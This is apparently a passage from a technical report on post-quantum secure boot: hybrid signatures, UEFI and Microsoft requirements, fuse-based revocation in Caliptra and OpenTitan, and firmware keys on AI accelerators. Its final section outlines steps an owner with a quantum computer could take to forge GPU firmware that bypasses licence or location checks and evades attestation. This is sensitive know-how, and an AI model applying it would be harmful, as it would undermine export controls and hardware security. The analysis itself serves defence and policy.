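4. Otherwise, the image fails.

The third check is an "or" rule. Yao and Brogan's webinar slides, *Post Quantum Computing* (2026), give the example of an image with one RSA signature and one composite ML-DSA and ECDSA signature. A PC that trusts both signers accepts RSA *or* (ML-DSA *and* ECDSA), so a forger only needs to break RSA.

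The firmware would check signatures in the order they appear and stop at the first one it accepts. If the RSA signature comes first, a PC that trusts both signers never checks the composite signature. It could run for years without using its post-quantum code, and a fault in that code might appear only when somebody revokes the RSA certificate.

The white paper treats updates to the lists and keys themselves differently, allowing exactly one signature on each, although a composite counts as one. An update therefore cannot carry both an RSA signature for old PCs and a composite for new ones, so Microsoft or the PC maker would have to issue two versions.

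The UEFI Forum had not approved these proposals when it published them, and the white paper tells manufacturers not to ship products based on it. The proposals do not require a particular post-quantum algorithm, because rules differ between countries and the editors expect the algorithms to change.

### Microsoft's requirements

Microsoft requires PC makers to plan support for the composite of ML-DSA-87 and ECDSA P-384, according to its page "PQC Requirements for UEFI Secure Boot on Windows Devices" (updated 24 November 2026). Linington reports in *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot* (2026) that support for ML-DSA alone is not a substitute. Microsoft also tells manufacturers to plan around UEFI 2.12, which the UEFI Forum has not yet published.

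The feature stays off by default in Windows 11 27H2, and PC makers can choose whether to offer it. Microsoft plans to make post-quantum trust the default for all new systems in its 2028 release cycle. During the migration, an image can carry Microsoft's existing classical signature as well as a composite one. The firmware must check each independently, and revoking one must not revoke the other.

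Composite certificates take up much more space than classical ones. Each contains a verification key of about 2.7 kilobytes and usually a signature of about 4.7 kilobytes. Microsoft plans seven new certificate authorities, according to TecStudio's *Windows 11 27H2 prepara Secure Boot para criptografia pós-quântica* (2026) ("Windows 11 27H2 prepares Secure Boot for post-quantum cryptography"). Seven full certificates would take about 52 kilobytes. Microsoft therefore requires at least 256 kilobytes of flash for the settings that Windows and Secure Boot use. It also wants firmware to be able to store a short hash of a certificate instead of the full certificate, much as chips store a hash of a key in fuses.

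### When the PC becomes quantum-resistant

According to TecStudio, the new certificates will be used alongside the current ones. They will not protect a PC from a quantum computer while the PC still trusts the old certificates.

| What the firmware trusts | What a forger has to break |
|---|---|
| Classical certificates only | The classical algorithm |
| Classical and composite certificates | The classical algorithm |
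| Composite certificates for images, but a classical key for updating the lists | The classical algorithm |
| Composite certificates only | ML-DSA-87 and ECDSA P-384 |

The third row is easy to overlook. Updates to the trusted and revocation lists need a signature from a "key exchange key", and the PC maker's "platform key" authorises changes to those keys. A forger who breaks a classical key exchange key can add their own certificate to the trusted list. Under the April proposals, an existing key exchange key could also authorise a new one. The forger could then add their own key, even an ML-DSA key, which would remain after Microsoft revoked the classical certificates. The PC therefore has to stop trusting classical keys at all three levels before anyone can forge the signatures. Microsoft's seven planned authorities cover all three.

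Under the white paper's proposal, firmware would ignore certificate expiry dates, because a PC's clock may be wrong or an attacker may have changed it. A classical certificate from 2023 would therefore stay trusted in 2040 unless somebody removed or revoked it.

Revoking trust in the classical certificate will stop a PC from booting an old recovery disk or running graphics card firmware that the maker never re-signed. This is a reason to delay, and Microsoft appears not to have announced a date for ending trust in the classical certificates. A company that controls all its machines and images can revoke trust earlier than a home user with old hardware.

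An "or" rule is reasonable in UEFI because an update can remove it. In a chip's ROM, the same rule leaves the chip open to forgery for as long as it runs, unless the designers included a way to turn the old algorithm off, such as a fuse. The ROM check also runs before the UEFI check, so if it accepts RSA alone, a forger with physical access can replace the UEFI firmware, including its composite check.

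### The case for pairing ML-DSA with a classical signature

The first reason to use a hybrid on a chip that requires both signatures to verify is that ML-DSA might fail while the classical algorithm is still secure. ML-DSA could fail because of an advance in attacks on lattices or a bug in new code. The IESG's announcement describes composites as suitable for operators who want extra protection against either.

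The classical half helps only until someone breaks it. For the example chip that ships in 2029 and retires in 2040, a CRQC in 2035 would end the benefit after six of the eleven years. If an attack on ML-DSA appeared in 2032, the owner would have three years to replace the chip instead of none. That is enough time to plan and buy new hardware, but the old chip would still need replacing before 2040.

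The case for hybrid signing also assumes that the two algorithms fail independently. ML-DSA and elliptic-curve signatures rely on different mathematics, so an attack on one would probably not carry over to the other. But the two keys often share weak points in the signing process. If both are in the same HSM and the same login controls them, an intruder who can request one signature can request both. A hybrid gives more protection if the manufacturer keeps the keys in separate HSMs under different staff, though ordinary composite software may not support this.

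The direct overhead of hybrid signing is small. The composite Microsoft chose adds about 100 bytes to a 4,627-byte signature, and the elliptic-curve key adds about 97 bytes to a 2,592-byte verification key. Based on the separate Cortex-M7 boot times in the previous section, checking both ML-DSA and ECDSA on P-256 should take no more than about 7.5 milliseconds. The larger P-384 curve would be slower.

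### The case against

The NSA accepts that a hybrid guards against a mathematical breakthrough, but in its experience more security products fail through errors in implementation or configuration than through weak algorithms. Extra cryptographic code creates more chances for error and takes effort away from testing. In the earlier example, the "and" rule cut the chance of forgery from 5% to 2%. If the extra code had more than a 3% chance of introducing a flaw that let forged firmware through, the chip would be safer without it.

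Most bugs in the classical half could not make the chip less safe than one that checks only ML-DSA. Even if a faulty ECDSA check accepted every signature, the chip would still require a valid ML-DSA signature. The dangerous bugs are in the code that separates the two signatures or combines the results, and in memory errors that let an attacker take over the ROM before either check finishes. The code for separating and combining can be short, so the NSA's objection is weaker for a ROM that always requires both signatures than for a network protocol in which two computers negotiate their algorithms.

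The agency also warns that hybrids require a second migration later, when users drop the classical half. A server operator would have to carry out that migration, but a chip with both checks in ROM can keep making the classical check after it has become useless. The manufacturer then has to keep producing classical signatures until the last chip retires. For the example chip, that could be in 2043, eight years after NIST's ban on RSA and elliptic curves takes effect, and new HSMs may no longer support those algorithms.

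The "and" rule also makes it easier to lose the ability to sign, a drawback the NSA does not mention. If either signing key is lost, the manufacturer cannot issue an update. If each key independently has a 10% chance of being lost over the product's life, the chance of losing at least one is 19%. Backups reduce this risk for ML-DSA and ECDSA, whose keys operators can copy safely, but the manufacturer still has to preserve two keys for 14 years instead of one.

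The NSA is also concerned about interoperability, because everyone involved has to support the same algorithms and the same way of combining them. A manufacturer that controls both the signing software and the ROM can settle this by itself. PC firmware is harder, since Microsoft, PC makers and card makers all have to agree. The agency predicted that choices about how to combine algorithms could delay standards too. The working group's long debate gives that some support, as does the 20-month gap between ML-DSA becoming a standard in August 2024 and the approval of its composite version.

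A composite is a sensible choice for a commercial manufacturer that has decided on ML-DSA, needs the chip to last beyond the early 2030s and can test the combined code thoroughly. It does not justify delaying a tape-out, because an ML-DSA check in the ROM provides the protection against a quantum computer that a classical check lacks, whether or not the two are combined.

### What governments ask for

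The NSA does not require hybrids in National Security Systems, because it has analysed the CNSA 2.0 algorithms itself and trusts them. It tells owners not to use hybrids on mission systems except where it specifically recommends them for standardisation or interoperability. Its one worked example does not apply to firmware, because it concerns a network protocol in which ML-KEM's large keys do not fit in the first message.

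Microsoft's requirement could therefore create a problem for owners of Windows PCs in National Security Systems. The composite includes ML-DSA-87, the version the NSA requires, but Microsoft will not accept ML-DSA alone. The agency acknowledges that "product availability and interoperability requirements may lead to adopting hybrid solutions", which probably covers this case. A PC maker that sells to the military should ask for confirmation.

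In papers from 2022 and 2023, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, took much the same position as Germany's BSI, which wants ML-DSA paired with a classical scheme. ANSSI wants hybrids during the first phases of the migration and expects to make them optional sometime after 2030. Like the BSI, it accepts hash-based signatures on their own.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a position closer to the NSA's. In its guidance on preparing for post-quantum cryptography, it treats hybrids as an interim measure. For signatures, it leans towards a single move to post-quantum algorithms, because a hybrid stage means running either two sets of certificates or a more complicated combined set.

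The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust ML-DSA, and the lattice results of November 2026 make the European position somewhat easier to defend. A manufacturer that sells in both the US and Europe could build a ROM that supports ML-DSA-87 alone and in a composite, and set the choice in fuses for each customer. A chip fused for the composite must never accept an ML-DSA-87 signature alone.

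### Whether a hash-based signature needs a partner

Adding a classical signature to LMS, XMSS or SLH-DSA gives little extra mathematical protection. These schemes fail only if their hash function does, and RSA and ECDSA also hash the firmware before signing it. An attacker who could find a second image with the same hash as a genuine one could reuse the genuine image's RSA or ECDSA signature. The fuse check also depends on a hash. A few kinds of hash failure would break LMS but leave ECDSA secure, especially if the two used different hash functions, but these failures are much less likely than an advance in attacks on lattice-based schemes.

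The case for a partner is stronger with LMS and XMSS. If the HSM reuses a one-time key and the device requires both signatures to verify, a forger still has to break the other algorithm. An ECDSA partner would block such forgeries until a CRQC exists, which could give the manufacturer years to replace the affected chips. SLH-DSA has no state to mismanage, so a partner would protect it only against bugs in its own code.

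ML-DSA is a better algorithm to pair with LMS than ECDSA, because it would still protect against forgery if an attacker had a quantum computer. With the LMS settings from the earlier sections, the two signatures together take 6,247 bytes, less than the 7,856 bytes of the smallest SLH-DSA signature in FIPS 205. To forge both signatures, an attacker would need either a failure of the hash functions or both a reused LMS one-time key and a break of ML-DSA.

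CNSA 2.0 approves both algorithms for firmware, but the NSA's definition of a hybrid also covers pairs of quantum-resistant algorithms, so a vendor should ask whether requiring both signatures is allowed. The composite specification does not cover this pair, so the designer would have to write the "and" rule into the ROM and fuse one hash of the two keys. The manufacturer would still have to manage state and protect the LMS key against loss. For a commercial product, SLH-DSA alone is simpler.

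## What can change after a chip is made

The algorithms in a chip's ROM and the rule for combining them are fixed once the chip leaves the factory. A manufacturer can still change some other things, and engineers often call all of these changes "cryptographic agility". But many chips that allow a new key do not allow a new algorithm, and a new RSA key does not protect against a CRQC.

### Four kinds of change

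| Change | What the chip needs | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a key | A spare verification key, or an empty fuse slot that is still writable | A filled slot cannot take another key |
| Revoking a key | An unused fuse for that key | The chip never accepts the key again |
| Switching algorithms | A second signature check in the ROM, keys for it, and a fuse that selects it | The chip cannot go back to the old setting |
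| Adding an algorithm | Rewritable boot code that runs before the check | Nothing, as long as the code stays rewritable |

The Open Compute Project requires secure boot designs to allow key revocation or key rotation. A chip with three RSA keys can meet that requirement and still have no defence against a quantum computer. For example, NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a computer module for robots and other machines, supports three verification keys, according to NVIDIA's *PKC Key Revocation*. All three must be of the same type and strength, so if the first is an RSA key, the other two must be as well.

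Revocation also works differently from chip to chip. The newer Jetson Thor supports up to 16 keys. According to NVIDIA's *Fuse Configuration File*, the manufacturer fuses a single hash that covers the hashes of all 16, so it has to create every key before it fuses the first chip. With revocation enabled, Thor rejects every key numbered below the active one. If someone steals key 9, the manufacturer has to move to key 10 and give up keys 0 to 8 too, even if they are safe.

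A list of keys in rewritable memory can be changed after the chip is made. OpenTitan stores a chip owner's keys this way. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, a new owner's keys arrive in a signed message, and boot code in flash checks the signature before storing them in one of two slots. The drawback is that the chip has to authenticate the list, because software can change it. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* notes that an unchangeable list may not need this check and so allows a faster boot.

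Adding an algorithm to the first signature check is the hardest change. Some chips let the ROM load a patch, but if the ROM checks the patch with RSA, anyone who can forge RSA signatures can also supply a patch. A patch burned into fuses needs no signature, but fuse memory rarely has room for the code for a whole signature check.

### A ROM that knows only RSA

Most of a chip's boot code is usually rewritable even if its first check is not. OpenTitan, for example, has at least three boot stages, with the first in ROM and the rest in flash, according to its *Manifest Format*. The manufacturer of an RSA-only chip can therefore write a new bootloader with an ML-DSA check and verification key, sign it with RSA and send it out as an ordinary update. From then on, the bootloader runs only operating systems with a valid ML-DSA signature, and the running firmware can reject any update without one.

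The ML-DSA check stops a forger who can only send updates over the network, because the running firmware rejects an image that has only a forged RSA signature. A forger who can write to the flash directly can still install a bootloader that skips the check, because the ROM will accept the forged RSA signature. Someone holding the device can do this, and so can malware that has taken over the operating system, unless the bootloader write-protects its own part of the flash until the next restart. Where the hardware supports write protection, the manufacturer should turn it on in the same update.

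A server owner can also put a separate security chip on the circuit board to check the flash before the main chip starts. This adds a post-quantum check without changing the old ROM. But CHIPS Alliance (2025) warns in the main Caliptra 2.0 specification that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass such a chip by inserting a device into the wires between it and the flash. The separate chip therefore helps most against malware.

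### Old firmware with a valid signature

A new bootloader also gives little protection if an attacker can reinstall the old one. Suppose version 1 of a bootloader checks the operating system with ECDSA on the P-256 curve, version 2 checks it with ML-DSA, and the ROM checks both bootloaders with RSA. If P-256 is broken before RSA, an attacker can copy version 1 from an old update file, write it to the flash, and forge a P-256 signature on a malicious operating system. The RSA signature on version 1 is genuine, so version 1 still passes the ROM's check.

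Chips prevent a return to older firmware with a version counter stored in fuses. The signed part of each image contains a security version number, and the ROM refuses any image whose number is lower than the counter, even if its signature is valid. Once version 2 is in place, the manufacturer burns another fuse to raise the counter, and version 1 permanently stops working on that chip.

The counter does not stop an attacker who can forge the signature covering the version number, because the attacker can set that number to any value. It complements revocation and a change of algorithm but cannot replace either.

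Counters can also run out. Caliptra 2.x has 128 fuses for the version of its own firmware, one for each step. The specification requires at least 64 steps, which manufacturers are expected to use sparingly. A chip that has to last from 2029 to 2043 could use about nine of 128 steps a year, so the manufacturer should raise the counter only when an old version has become dangerous. It should also wait until the new version has proved reliable, because the chip cannot return to the old one after the counter goes up.

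Caliptra's ROM provides some protection during that wait. It gives the firmware a secret that depends on its version number, using a hash chain like the ones in LMS. According to CHIPS Alliance, the secret for version 7 is a one-way function of the secret for version 8. Version 8 can compute the older secret and read data encrypted with it, but version 7 can't compute the newer one. An attacker who restores version 7 before the counter goes up therefore can't read data that version 8 encrypted with its own secret.

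A chip can also have a fuse that turns the counter off. Caliptra includes one for servers in which a separate chip prevents rollback. Burning the fuse is permanent, so a manufacturer should first be sure that the separate chip prevents rollback.

### Caliptra 1.x and its dormant LMS check

A manufacturer can change which signatures a chip checks after it is made if the designers planned for it, as Caliptra's did. Caliptra's first version, from March 2024, always checks an ECDSA signature on the P-384 curve. Its ROM also contains an LMS check, which one fuse setting controls. According to CHIPS Alliance, the ROM checks only ECDSA when the setting is 0 and requires both signatures when it is 1. A manufacturer can therefore sell the chip with the LMS check off and permanently turn it on years later, provided that it left the fuse writable.

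Three other things have to be in place before the manufacturer burns that fuse:

- The chip's fused key hash has to cover LMS keys whose signing keys still exist.
- The flash has to hold firmware with both signatures, in the recovery copy as well as the main one. Otherwise the chip will reject everything it has at the next start.
- The manufacturer has to be able to go on making LMS signatures for as long as it wants to issue updates.

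The ROM specification describes the key hash in two ways. Its list of fuses defines the hash as covering four elliptic-curve keys and 32 LMS keys, but its account of the boot check includes the LMS keys only "if LMS verification is enabled". If the second description is literally true, turning on LMS changes the hash the ROM computes, and a chip whose fuses held the right value before will no longer boot. The first description is probably correct, since the fuse that enables LMS would be of little use otherwise, but a manufacturer should burn that fuse on a few test chips before relying on it.

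### How Caliptra 2.x pairs its signatures

Version 2.0, from July 2025, added ML-DSA-87. Under the version 2.1 ROM specification, an image has an ECDSA signature and either an ML-DSA-87 or an LMS signature. The ROM rejects the image unless both signatures are valid (the "and" rule). The image format has no type for firmware with only a classical signature.

A cloud company that owns the chips can also require its own pair of signatures. If the fuses contain a hash of the owner's keys, the ROM checks two signatures from the manufacturer and two from the owner. According to the main specification, the owner can burn this hash after delivery. A forger with both of the manufacturer's signing keys still cannot install firmware on those chips without the owner's keys.

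The fuses hold the following:

| Fuses | Bits | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's key hash | 384 | Covers the lists of accepted keys |
| Post-quantum key type | 2 | Selects ML-DSA or LMS |
| ECDSA revocation | 4 | One bit for each key |
| LMS revocation | 32 | One bit for each key |
| ML-DSA revocation | 4 | One bit for each key |
| Owner's key hash | 384 | Covers the owner's pair of keys |
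| Firmware version | 128 | Refuses older firmware |
| Rollback check off | 1 | Permanently disables the version check |

To revoke a key, the manufacturer burns its bit, and the ROM then rejects any image signed with that key. Keys can be revoked in any order, unlike on Jetson Thor. The image identifies its ECDSA key and its post-quantum key separately, and the ROM checks each against its own list. As the specification describes it, the ROM does not require the two keys to belong to the same pair, so it accepts any of 16 combinations of ECDSA and ML-DSA keys. An attacker who steals the ECDSA key from one pair and the ML-DSA key from another could therefore sign an image that the ROM accepts, which is the weakness described in the section on hybrid signing. The manufacturer can limit this risk by revoking a stolen key promptly, even if the other key in its pair is safe.

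The 32 LMS keys address much of the state problem. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating them in several HSMs in different places, so that the manufacturer can still sign if one HSM is lost. Together the keys can produce about a million signatures. The fuses cannot reject a single one-time key, but if an HSM reuses one, the manufacturer can revoke the whole LMS key it belongs to and continue with another.

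A chip may be able to revoke fewer LMS keys than it holds. Fuses sometimes fail to burn properly, so designers store important bits two or three times. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses*, which documents reference boot code for the processor that loads Caliptra's fuse values, notes that duplicating the revocation bits in software leaves 16 or fewer usable bits for 32 keys. The usual error-correcting codes don't help, because they treat a bit burned later as an error.

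### Switching between LMS and ML-DSA

A manufacturer worried about the security of lattice cryptography might want to sell chips that check ML-DSA signatures, then switch the chips to LMS if someone breaks ML-DSA. The Caliptra 2.x ROM contains the code for both checks, but the fuses complicate the switch.

In the recommended layout, the key-type fuses read 01 for ML-DSA and 11 for LMS. Fuses only change from 0 to 1, so the encoding would allow a move from ML-DSA to LMS but not back. Even that move is doubtful, because the same page recommends error correction for this field, and a bit burned later could make the field unreadable. The chip's key hash also covers a list of ML-DSA keys, so no list of LMS keys would match it.

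Larger designs avoid this problem with extra slots. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* lists 16 slots for the manufacturer's key hash, each with its own key type and revocation bits. A mask records which slots are valid. A manufacturer could fill one slot with the hash for its ML-DSA keys and another with the hash for its LMS keys, and later switch the chip from one to the other.

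The manufacturer may have to fill both key slots at the factory. The guide lists the key hashes and key types as set during manufacturing, and only the revocation bits and version counters as set in the field. The main specification lists the key type as programmable in the field, but its fuse table is marked as needing an update. Chip designers can also change the fuse layout. Once a manufacturer has locked a group of fuses, nobody can write to it again except to erase secrets when the chip is scrapped. A buyer who plans to switch later should get the chip maker's own fuse map and ask which groups are locked at delivery.

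Anyone who can burn a chip's fuses can also disable the chip, for example by revoking keys its firmware needs. The main specification therefore requires chip makers to authorise changes in the field but lets them choose the method. CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* describes an interface that lets other parts of the system write individual fuses by command. If the chip authorises these commands by checking an RSA or ECDSA signature, someone with a CRQC could forge them, so this check also has to be quantum-resistant.

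### Products with a post-quantum boot check

Several products now advertise post-quantum secure boot, but the phrase can refer to any stage.

| Product | Where the post-quantum check takes place | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan Earl Grey | ROM | SLH-DSA, with ECDSA P-256 |
| Caliptra 2.x | ROM | LMS or ML-DSA-87, with ECDSA P-384 |
| Altera Agilex 3 and 5 | Hardware root of trust | ML-DSA |
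| AMD Versal with wolfBoot | A later bootloader | ML-DSA |
| Dell Pro PCs | Embedded controller | Post-quantum, type not stated |

OpenTitan's Earl Grey is a complete security chip, unlike Caliptra, which is a block inside a larger chip. *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes slots for four ECDSA keys of 68 bytes each and four SLH-DSA keys of 40 bytes each. With a 32-byte hash to detect errors, they take only 464 bytes. One key of each kind is for testing and repair, which leaves three of each for normal use. The factory locks the keys but leaves a separate record of each slot's state writable, and that state can go from blank to provisioned to revoked. A manufacturer can therefore revoke keys in the field but cannot install new ones, so it has to include every spare at the start.

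Algorithms usually change through a new ROM for new chips, as they did in OpenTitan. An earlier design checked RSA signatures with up to eight stored 3,072-bit keys. The current ROM checks ECDSA and SLH-DSA signatures instead, but chips with the old ROM did not change. Earl Grey does offer one choice of algorithm. A setting stored with each SLH-DSA key selects either the standard 128-bit version or a variant with smaller signatures, meant for about a million signatures per key. No fuse can make this variant match NIST's draft versions, which allow about 17 million signatures per key.

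Altera's Agilex 3 and 5 are FPGAs, chips that load their circuit design at start-up, so a forged image could change the circuits as well as the software. Ivezic (2026), in *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs*, calls them the first general-purpose FPGA family with post-quantum cryptography at the hardware root of trust. The root of trust is the right place for it, but a buyer should still ask whether the chip can be set to refuse images that have only a classical signature.

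wolfBoot is a bootloader that can run on AMD's Versal chips, which combine processors with FPGA circuits. The chip loads wolfBoot from rewritable storage after AMD's boot code has started, so wolfBoot's ML-DSA check protects the operating system and whatever else loads later. Installing wolfBoot cannot change the signature check in AMD's ROM. If that ROM accepts only RSA or ECDSA signatures, someone who can forge one and write to the flash can replace wolfBoot.

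Stevens (2026), in *Dell brings post-quantum cryptography to the root of trust*, reports that Dell Pro PCs use a post-quantum algorithm in the embedded controller, a small processor that is the first part of the PC to fetch code. Rick Martinez of Dell says the company wants the post-quantum check to be in the machine when the customer buys it. This covers only PCs, so a buyer of Dell's servers should ask for the same details about each model.

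### Migrating old and new chips together

A manufacturer that ships a new design in 2029 will probably have older chips in use for another ten years. Some of these may have a dormant post-quantum signature check, while others can verify only RSA or ECDSA signatures. The order of the migration steps matters, because burning a fuse too early can leave a chip with no firmware it will accept.

1. **Sort the chips by what their ROM can check.** For each model, the manufacturer records which fuses are still writable, how many spare keys remain and how far the version counter has advanced.
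2. **Create the new signing keys.** Backups, or spare HSMs in the case of LMS, have to be ready before any chip depends on these keys. New chips should not share a classical key with old ones, because old chips may trust that key on its own.
3. **Build an image for each generation.** One file often cannot serve all of them. Caliptra 1.x and 2.x images, for example, begin with different markers and arrange their keys differently. An update package can contain both and let the updater choose.
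4. **Install firmware with both signatures on chips with a dormant check.** This includes the recovery copy. The manufacturer then restarts some of the chips from each copy to confirm that both work.
5. **Burn the fuse that turns on the post-quantum check.** A small batch goes first. Caliptra includes its key-type or LMS setting in the measurements it reports, so an owner can confirm the change remotely.
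6. **Raise the version counter.** This can wait a few weeks, until the new firmware has proved reliable.
7. **Revoke keys that no remaining firmware needs.** The recovery copy counts as remaining firmware.

Caliptra can replace its running firmware without a restart only if the new image uses the same keys as the image it booted with. A data centre that changes keys therefore has to fully restart every machine, which can take months in a large fleet.

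For chips that can verify only classical signatures, the manufacturer can only move the later stages to ML-DSA, write-protect the first stage and raise the version counter. It must also keep the old signing key safe and usable, because these chips accept only a first stage signed with that key. The manufacturer should give owners a list of the affected models early, so that they can restrict physical access to the machines and plan to replace them before someone can forge the old signature.

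## Firmware keys in AI chips

AI accelerators are the chips that train and run large AI models. Their owners usually want secure boot to work because it keeps intruders out of expensive machines. But if a government enforces export controls by using firmware to verify the location of exported chips, the owner of a smuggled chip has a reason to bypass secure boot and replace that firmware.

### What NVIDIA's GPUs check

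NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs each contain a small Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which starts before everything else. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* and a study of the H100, a Hopper GPU, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, together give this order:

1. The FSP starts from ROM, which authenticates the FSP's own firmware. Some boards also have an external security chip, Microchip's CEC1736, that checks the same firmware.
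2. The driver on the host computer tells the FSP where to find the next stage. It also supplies a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA verification key and an RSA signature.
3. The FSP checks the signature and starts that stage.
4. That stage checks and starts the firmware that manages the GPU.

A CRQC could therefore forge the signature in step 3. The algorithm in step 1 matters more because nobody can change the ROM, but NVIDIA does not seem to have published which algorithm it uses there. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) state that the chip runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, but they leave the details of algorithms out of scope. Gu and colleagues list the lack of public specifications as an obstacle to their research, and they took the boot order partly from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer.

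If the RSA check in step 3 is in the FSP's updatable firmware, NVIDIA could add an ML-DSA check with an ordinary update. But a forger could still remove the ML-DSA check if the ROM accepts RSA or elliptic-curve signatures alone. The external chip helps against a CRQC only if it requires a quantum-resistant signature. Even then, the owner can rewire the circuit board it is on.

### The other manufacturers

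AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the Caliptra project in 2022. Microsoft says version 2.1 offers ML-DSA with protection against side-channel attacks. A company can help design Caliptra without using it, or its post-quantum check, in a particular accelerator.

| Accelerator | What the manufacturer has described | What a buyer still needs to ask |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | ROM root of trust, with RSA-3072 on a later stage | Which signature the ROM accepts, and any post-quantum plan |
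| AMD Instinct MI400 | Secure boot | Which signature the ROM accepts |
| Google TPU | Titan and Caliptra in Google's data centres | Whether the TPU's own ROM has a post-quantum check |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Microsoft's work on Caliptra | Whether Maia contains Caliptra, and in which mode |
| Amazon Trainium, Huawei Ascend | Not established | All of the above |

AMD (2026) advertises secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs for the MI400 series. Google's Titan is a separate chip between a machine's processor and its boot flash. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025), Titan checks the firmware's signature and version number, and its own firmware can be updated. The architecture described in Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* adds Caliptra for each chip package. Machine Herald (2026) reports, second-hand, that Google planned to put OpenTitan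 in its data centres in 2026. OpenTitan would bring a ROM with a hash-based check into the servers but would not change the ROM in a TPU.

Chip area is a poor reason to leave out a post-quantum signature check. Microsoft (2025) lists the sizes of Caliptra's parts, apparently in logic gates: 521,368 for the post-quantum accelerator, 270,156 for the elliptic-curve engine and 7,918 for the SHA-256 engine. At four transistors per gate, the post-quantum accelerator would use less than 0.01% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An LMS check could use the much smaller SHA-256 engine.

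### Whether the keys must last ten years

Few AI chips are likely to work in one data centre for ten years. Cloud companies spread the cost of servers over about five or six years in their accounts. In 2025 Alphabet used six years and Meta five and a half, while Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI hardware was improving quickly.

Older accelerators have stayed in use a little longer than their accounting lives, which are only estimates. NVIDIA launched the K80 in 2014, and Microsoft's Azure cloud rented it out from 2016 to 2023. The V100 came out in 2017, and Azure retired its main V100 machines in 2025. Newer chips may be replaced sooner, because a data centre that is short of electricity gains a lot from more efficient chips.

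A chip may stay in use after a cloud company retires it. The next owner may be a university, a smaller cloud company or a hobbyist, and the manufacturer may not know who it is. Export controls also make old chips more valuable to buyers who cannot get new ones. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that NVIDIA made $2.4 billion in one quarter selling less advanced chips in China. Chips may therefore stay in use longest where export controls matter most.

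A firmware signing key has to stay secure for longer than any one chip is in use. NVIDIA announced Hopper in 2022, so its design was probably frozen by 2021. In December 2026 the US government was still allowing, case by case, sales to China of the H200, a Hopper chip. A Hopper chip sold in 2026 and used for six years would retire in 2032, 11 years after the design freeze.

A new design could follow the same pattern, with a freeze in 2027, sales from 2028 to 2032 and seven years of use. The last chips would retire in 2039, so the signature check would have to stay secure for 12 years. If a CRQC appeared in 2035, those chips would be exposed for four years. Ten years is therefore a reasonable planning figure for the key, though it is probably too long for a typical chip.

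### Rules that depend on firmware

The US proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, a response to the smuggling of AI chips into China. A June 2026 version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-centre chips. The mechanism would have to show whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. It could be an inspection, a statement from a trusted US company, or secure software or firmware that exchanges signals between the chip and a server at a known location.

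The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geographic lock or physical changes to the chip for location checks. A location check would therefore have to work on existing hardware, so the existing boot check matters more.

The bill is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in March that it had approved the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). On 3 December, according to Faisal, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that leaders needed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed the package by 4 December, and the final wording may differ from the June text.

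The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's location-check requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA staff had told him privately that they could do the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

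Without waiting for the law, NVIDIA said on 30 November that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal in optical fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond.

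Other proposals go further than the bill. A licensing scheme would let the chip run at full speed only while it held a recent permission signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. Under a usage limit, the firmware would count the chip's work and slow the chip down once it had used up its allowance. Both schemes fail if the owner can install firmware that ignores the permission or the count.

### What a forged signature would allow

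On a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, an owner with access to a CRQC could take these steps:

1. Download an NVIDIA driver and read the RSA verification key from the firmware inside it. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA normally ships this firmware with the driver.
2. Use the CRQC to compute the signing key.
3. Change the firmware, for example to skip a licence check, and sign it.
4. Put the new firmware in the driver and restart the GPU.

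Forgers usually have trouble getting their firmware onto a device, but here the owner controls the host computer and its driver, and can load the firmware without opening the machine or writing to its flash memory. The same file should also work on other GPUs of that model, because one driver release supplies firmware for all of them, so they must accept the same key or one of a small set. NVIDIA has sold millions of Hopper GPUs, and an owner with 100,000 of them could install the forged firmware as an ordinary software update.

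A remote verifier might still detect forged firmware that passes the boot check. In confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the server's owner, the GPU sends the verifier a signed report containing hashes of its firmware. The verifier compares these with the values NVIDIA has published, and the hashes of forged firmware would not match, even though its signature is valid. To avoid detection, an attacker would also have to forge the report, which would be possible with a CRQC if the reporting keys are RSA or elliptic-curve keys. This check does not constrain an owner who never connects the chip to a verifier.

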